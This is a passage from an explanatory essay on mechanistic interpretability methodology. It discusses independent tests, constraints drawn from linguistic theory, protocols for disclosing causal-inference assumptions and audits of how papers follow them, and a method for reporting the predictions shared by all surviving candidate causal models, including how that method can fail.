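Researchers can eliminate candidate explanations by requiring them to pass different kinds of tests. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) derive a framework and methods from neuroscientists' long experience with the issues that critics of interpretability raise. Méloux and colleagues summarise the framework as saying that researchers should build explanations at several levels and put them through proper hypothesis tests. An explanation that satisfies many criteria then deserves more trust.

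The gain depends on how independent the criteria are. Suppose there are 1,000 wrong explanations, and 10% of them pass each of three tests. If the tests are independent, about one wrong explanation will pass all three. If the same explanations pass every time, 100 will. Two scores that measure the output after similar patches on the same inputs are probably closer to the second case. The false carry variable in Llama shows the benefit of using a different kind of test. It did very well on interchange interventions, but removing the plane that supposedly contained it hardly affected the model's additions.

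Williams and colleagues also recommend making more use of behaviour, by studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown and by looking for behavioural signatures of particular algorithms. The input (½,½) provides such a signature for the subtraction and addition algorithms. Behavioural evidence doesn't depend on an alignment map, so errors in the map don't affect it. However, it can't distinguish algorithms that give the same output for every input.

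### Constraints from linguistic theory

Another proposal is to use knowledge of the task to restrict the candidate explanations. In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris (2025) respond to Sutter and colleagues' finding that alignment maps are almost unconstrained. They would allow only maps to subspaces consistent with the rules linguists use to describe a language. They would also treat these rules as hypotheses about the network's internal causal structure, test them for necessity and sufficiency, and measure how localised the representations are.

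One of their examples is nasal assimilation, in which an *n* changes to match the following consonant. The form /sen+de/ comes out as [sende], but /sen+ge/ comes out as [seŋge], where ŋ is the sound at the end of "sing". If a model has an internal feature for this rule, removing the feature should produce [senge], and activating it where it doesn't belong should produce [seŋde]. These are precise predictions of forms the model wouldn't normally produce, so they could easily be false.

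Their other example, from Turkish, is a weaker test. For *kitapta* ("in the book"), they predict that neither removing nor activating the relevant feature will change the word. Intervening on an idle direction would also leave the word unchanged. They add that activating a real feature for vowel harmony should change a specific internal variable, but that test depends on having identified the variable correctly.

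Linguistic theory would exclude some of the absurd algorithms that linear maps can fit, such as one in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular. However, researchers can discover that a model doesn't follow a linguistic rule if they test the rule as a hypothesis, but if they admit only maps consistent with it, they may never see what the model does instead. Language models seem to add numbers with a helix rather than the schoolbook method, so their grammar may also differ from the textbook's. The theory also may not supply a single candidate, because linguists have rival accounts of many sound patterns, some with ordered rules and others with ranked constraints.

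### Stating the assumptions

If researchers can't avoid assumptions, they can at least state them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) examines what a given result establishes about a mechanism and what it leaves open. Lin and Liu address a similar concern by proposing a publication rule modelled on econometrics, where authors are expected to state the conditions under which their data support a causal conclusion. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification". For example, a high IIA validates an algorithm, but the optimiser may have found a spurious alignment.

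Their protocol has five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. If it does, name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how sensitive the conclusions are to it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

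For a variable that DAS has found with a rotation, the list might begin with the assumption that the network stores this variable in a linear subspace perpendicular to the others. The researcher could test whether the same procedure also fits an absurd target. If it does, the researcher can conclude only that the patch controls the output, which may still be useful. Lin and Liu's list for causal abstraction is less specific. It includes the requirements that the alignment hold under intervention and that the search find genuine alignments, but it omits which family of maps the researcher allowed, which is the most important choice according to the theorem of Sutter and colleagues.

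To show that such a rule is needed, Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without stating separately what the inference required. Only two clearly distinguished the score from the inference, and both were mainly about the failures of existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them all, so the counts don't measure how common the practice is.

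A larger audit covers 30 papers and reports that none has a section dedicated to assumptions. Between 19 and 26 substitute validation for identification, depending on how one resolves disagreements between the two coders. But the coders saw only abstracts and details such as the venue and year. An abstract can't show whether the main text has such a section, so the figure of zero out of 30 is much weaker evidence than it seems.

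The coders also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for substitution. Lin and Liu interpret the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly. It could equally mean that the coding rules were vague or that abstracts contain too little information.

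The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu also consider the objections that the field is engineering, that formal rules are premature, and that authors would fill the new section with boilerplate. They reply that the protocol applies only to papers that make causal claims, that it requires no particular causal framework, and that reviewers should look for substantive assumptions and tests. Disclosure lets a reader see which assumption excluded the other valid explanations, although it doesn't reduce their number.

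### Reporting what the candidates agree on

Researchers could also leave the choice open and report only what all the surviving explanations have in common. They should report shared predictions rather than shared components. In the XOR network with duplicate units, the circuits through $c_1$ and $c_2$ share neither unit, even though they give the same answer for every input.

Khanzadeh and colleagues developed a method for finding such agreement. It starts with a set $V$ of candidate causal models that fit the observations, and gives each possible intervention $q$ a cost $c(q)$ that grows with its distance from the observed state. The cheapest intervention that separates any two candidates costs

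$$\kappa(V)=\min_{P\neq P'\in V}\ \min\{\,c(q): P(q)\neq P'(q)\,\}.$$

While $\kappa(V)$ is at most a chosen limit $R$, the researcher performs a separating intervention on the real system and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. Once $\kappa(V)>R$, all remaining candidates make the same predictions for every permitted intervention within the limit $R$. If the true model was in the original set, these predictions are correct, even if several candidates remain.

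The circuit with 24 interpretations is a small example. Two of its interpretations disagree about the output only when the units $r$ and $s$ are both 0. On the input (0,0), both units are 1, and changing a single unit can't make them both 0. So if one of the two interpretations is right, we can predict the effect of changing any single unit without knowing which one it is. To predict the effect of every change to two units, we would have to set $r$ and $s$ to 0 and see what the network does.

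Khanzadeh and colleagues applied the method to 18 networks that solve the task with coloured digits. With $R=0.5$, on a scale where changing a digit from pure green to pure red counts as 1, the method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image. The predictions were within the required 0.05 of the network's output probability in all 1,728 runs in which the true model was among the candidates.

The guarantee can fail without warning if the true model is not among the candidates. In three of the networks, a separate pathway carried the information about the first digit, so setting the unit meant to represent it had no effect. The candidates all predicted the same effect, so the method did not test that prediction. When the researchers allowed interventions on that unit and set $R=1$, 97% of the runs ended with a false guarantee. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of these. If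 the shared predictions are wrong for a fraction $\rho$ of interventions, it takes about $\ln(1/\beta)/\rho$ random checks to find an error with probability $1-\beta$. For an error rate of 5% and a probability of 95%, that is about 60 checks.

The method therefore requires a complete enough list of candidates rather than a unique explanation. A longer list is safer, but the candidates on it may agree on less. These networks also had one known unit for each digit, so the researchers didn't have to search for an alignment. As Khanzadeh and colleagues note, a network with distributed representations would first need a learned alignment, and the guarantee would then also depend on which maps the researcher allowed.
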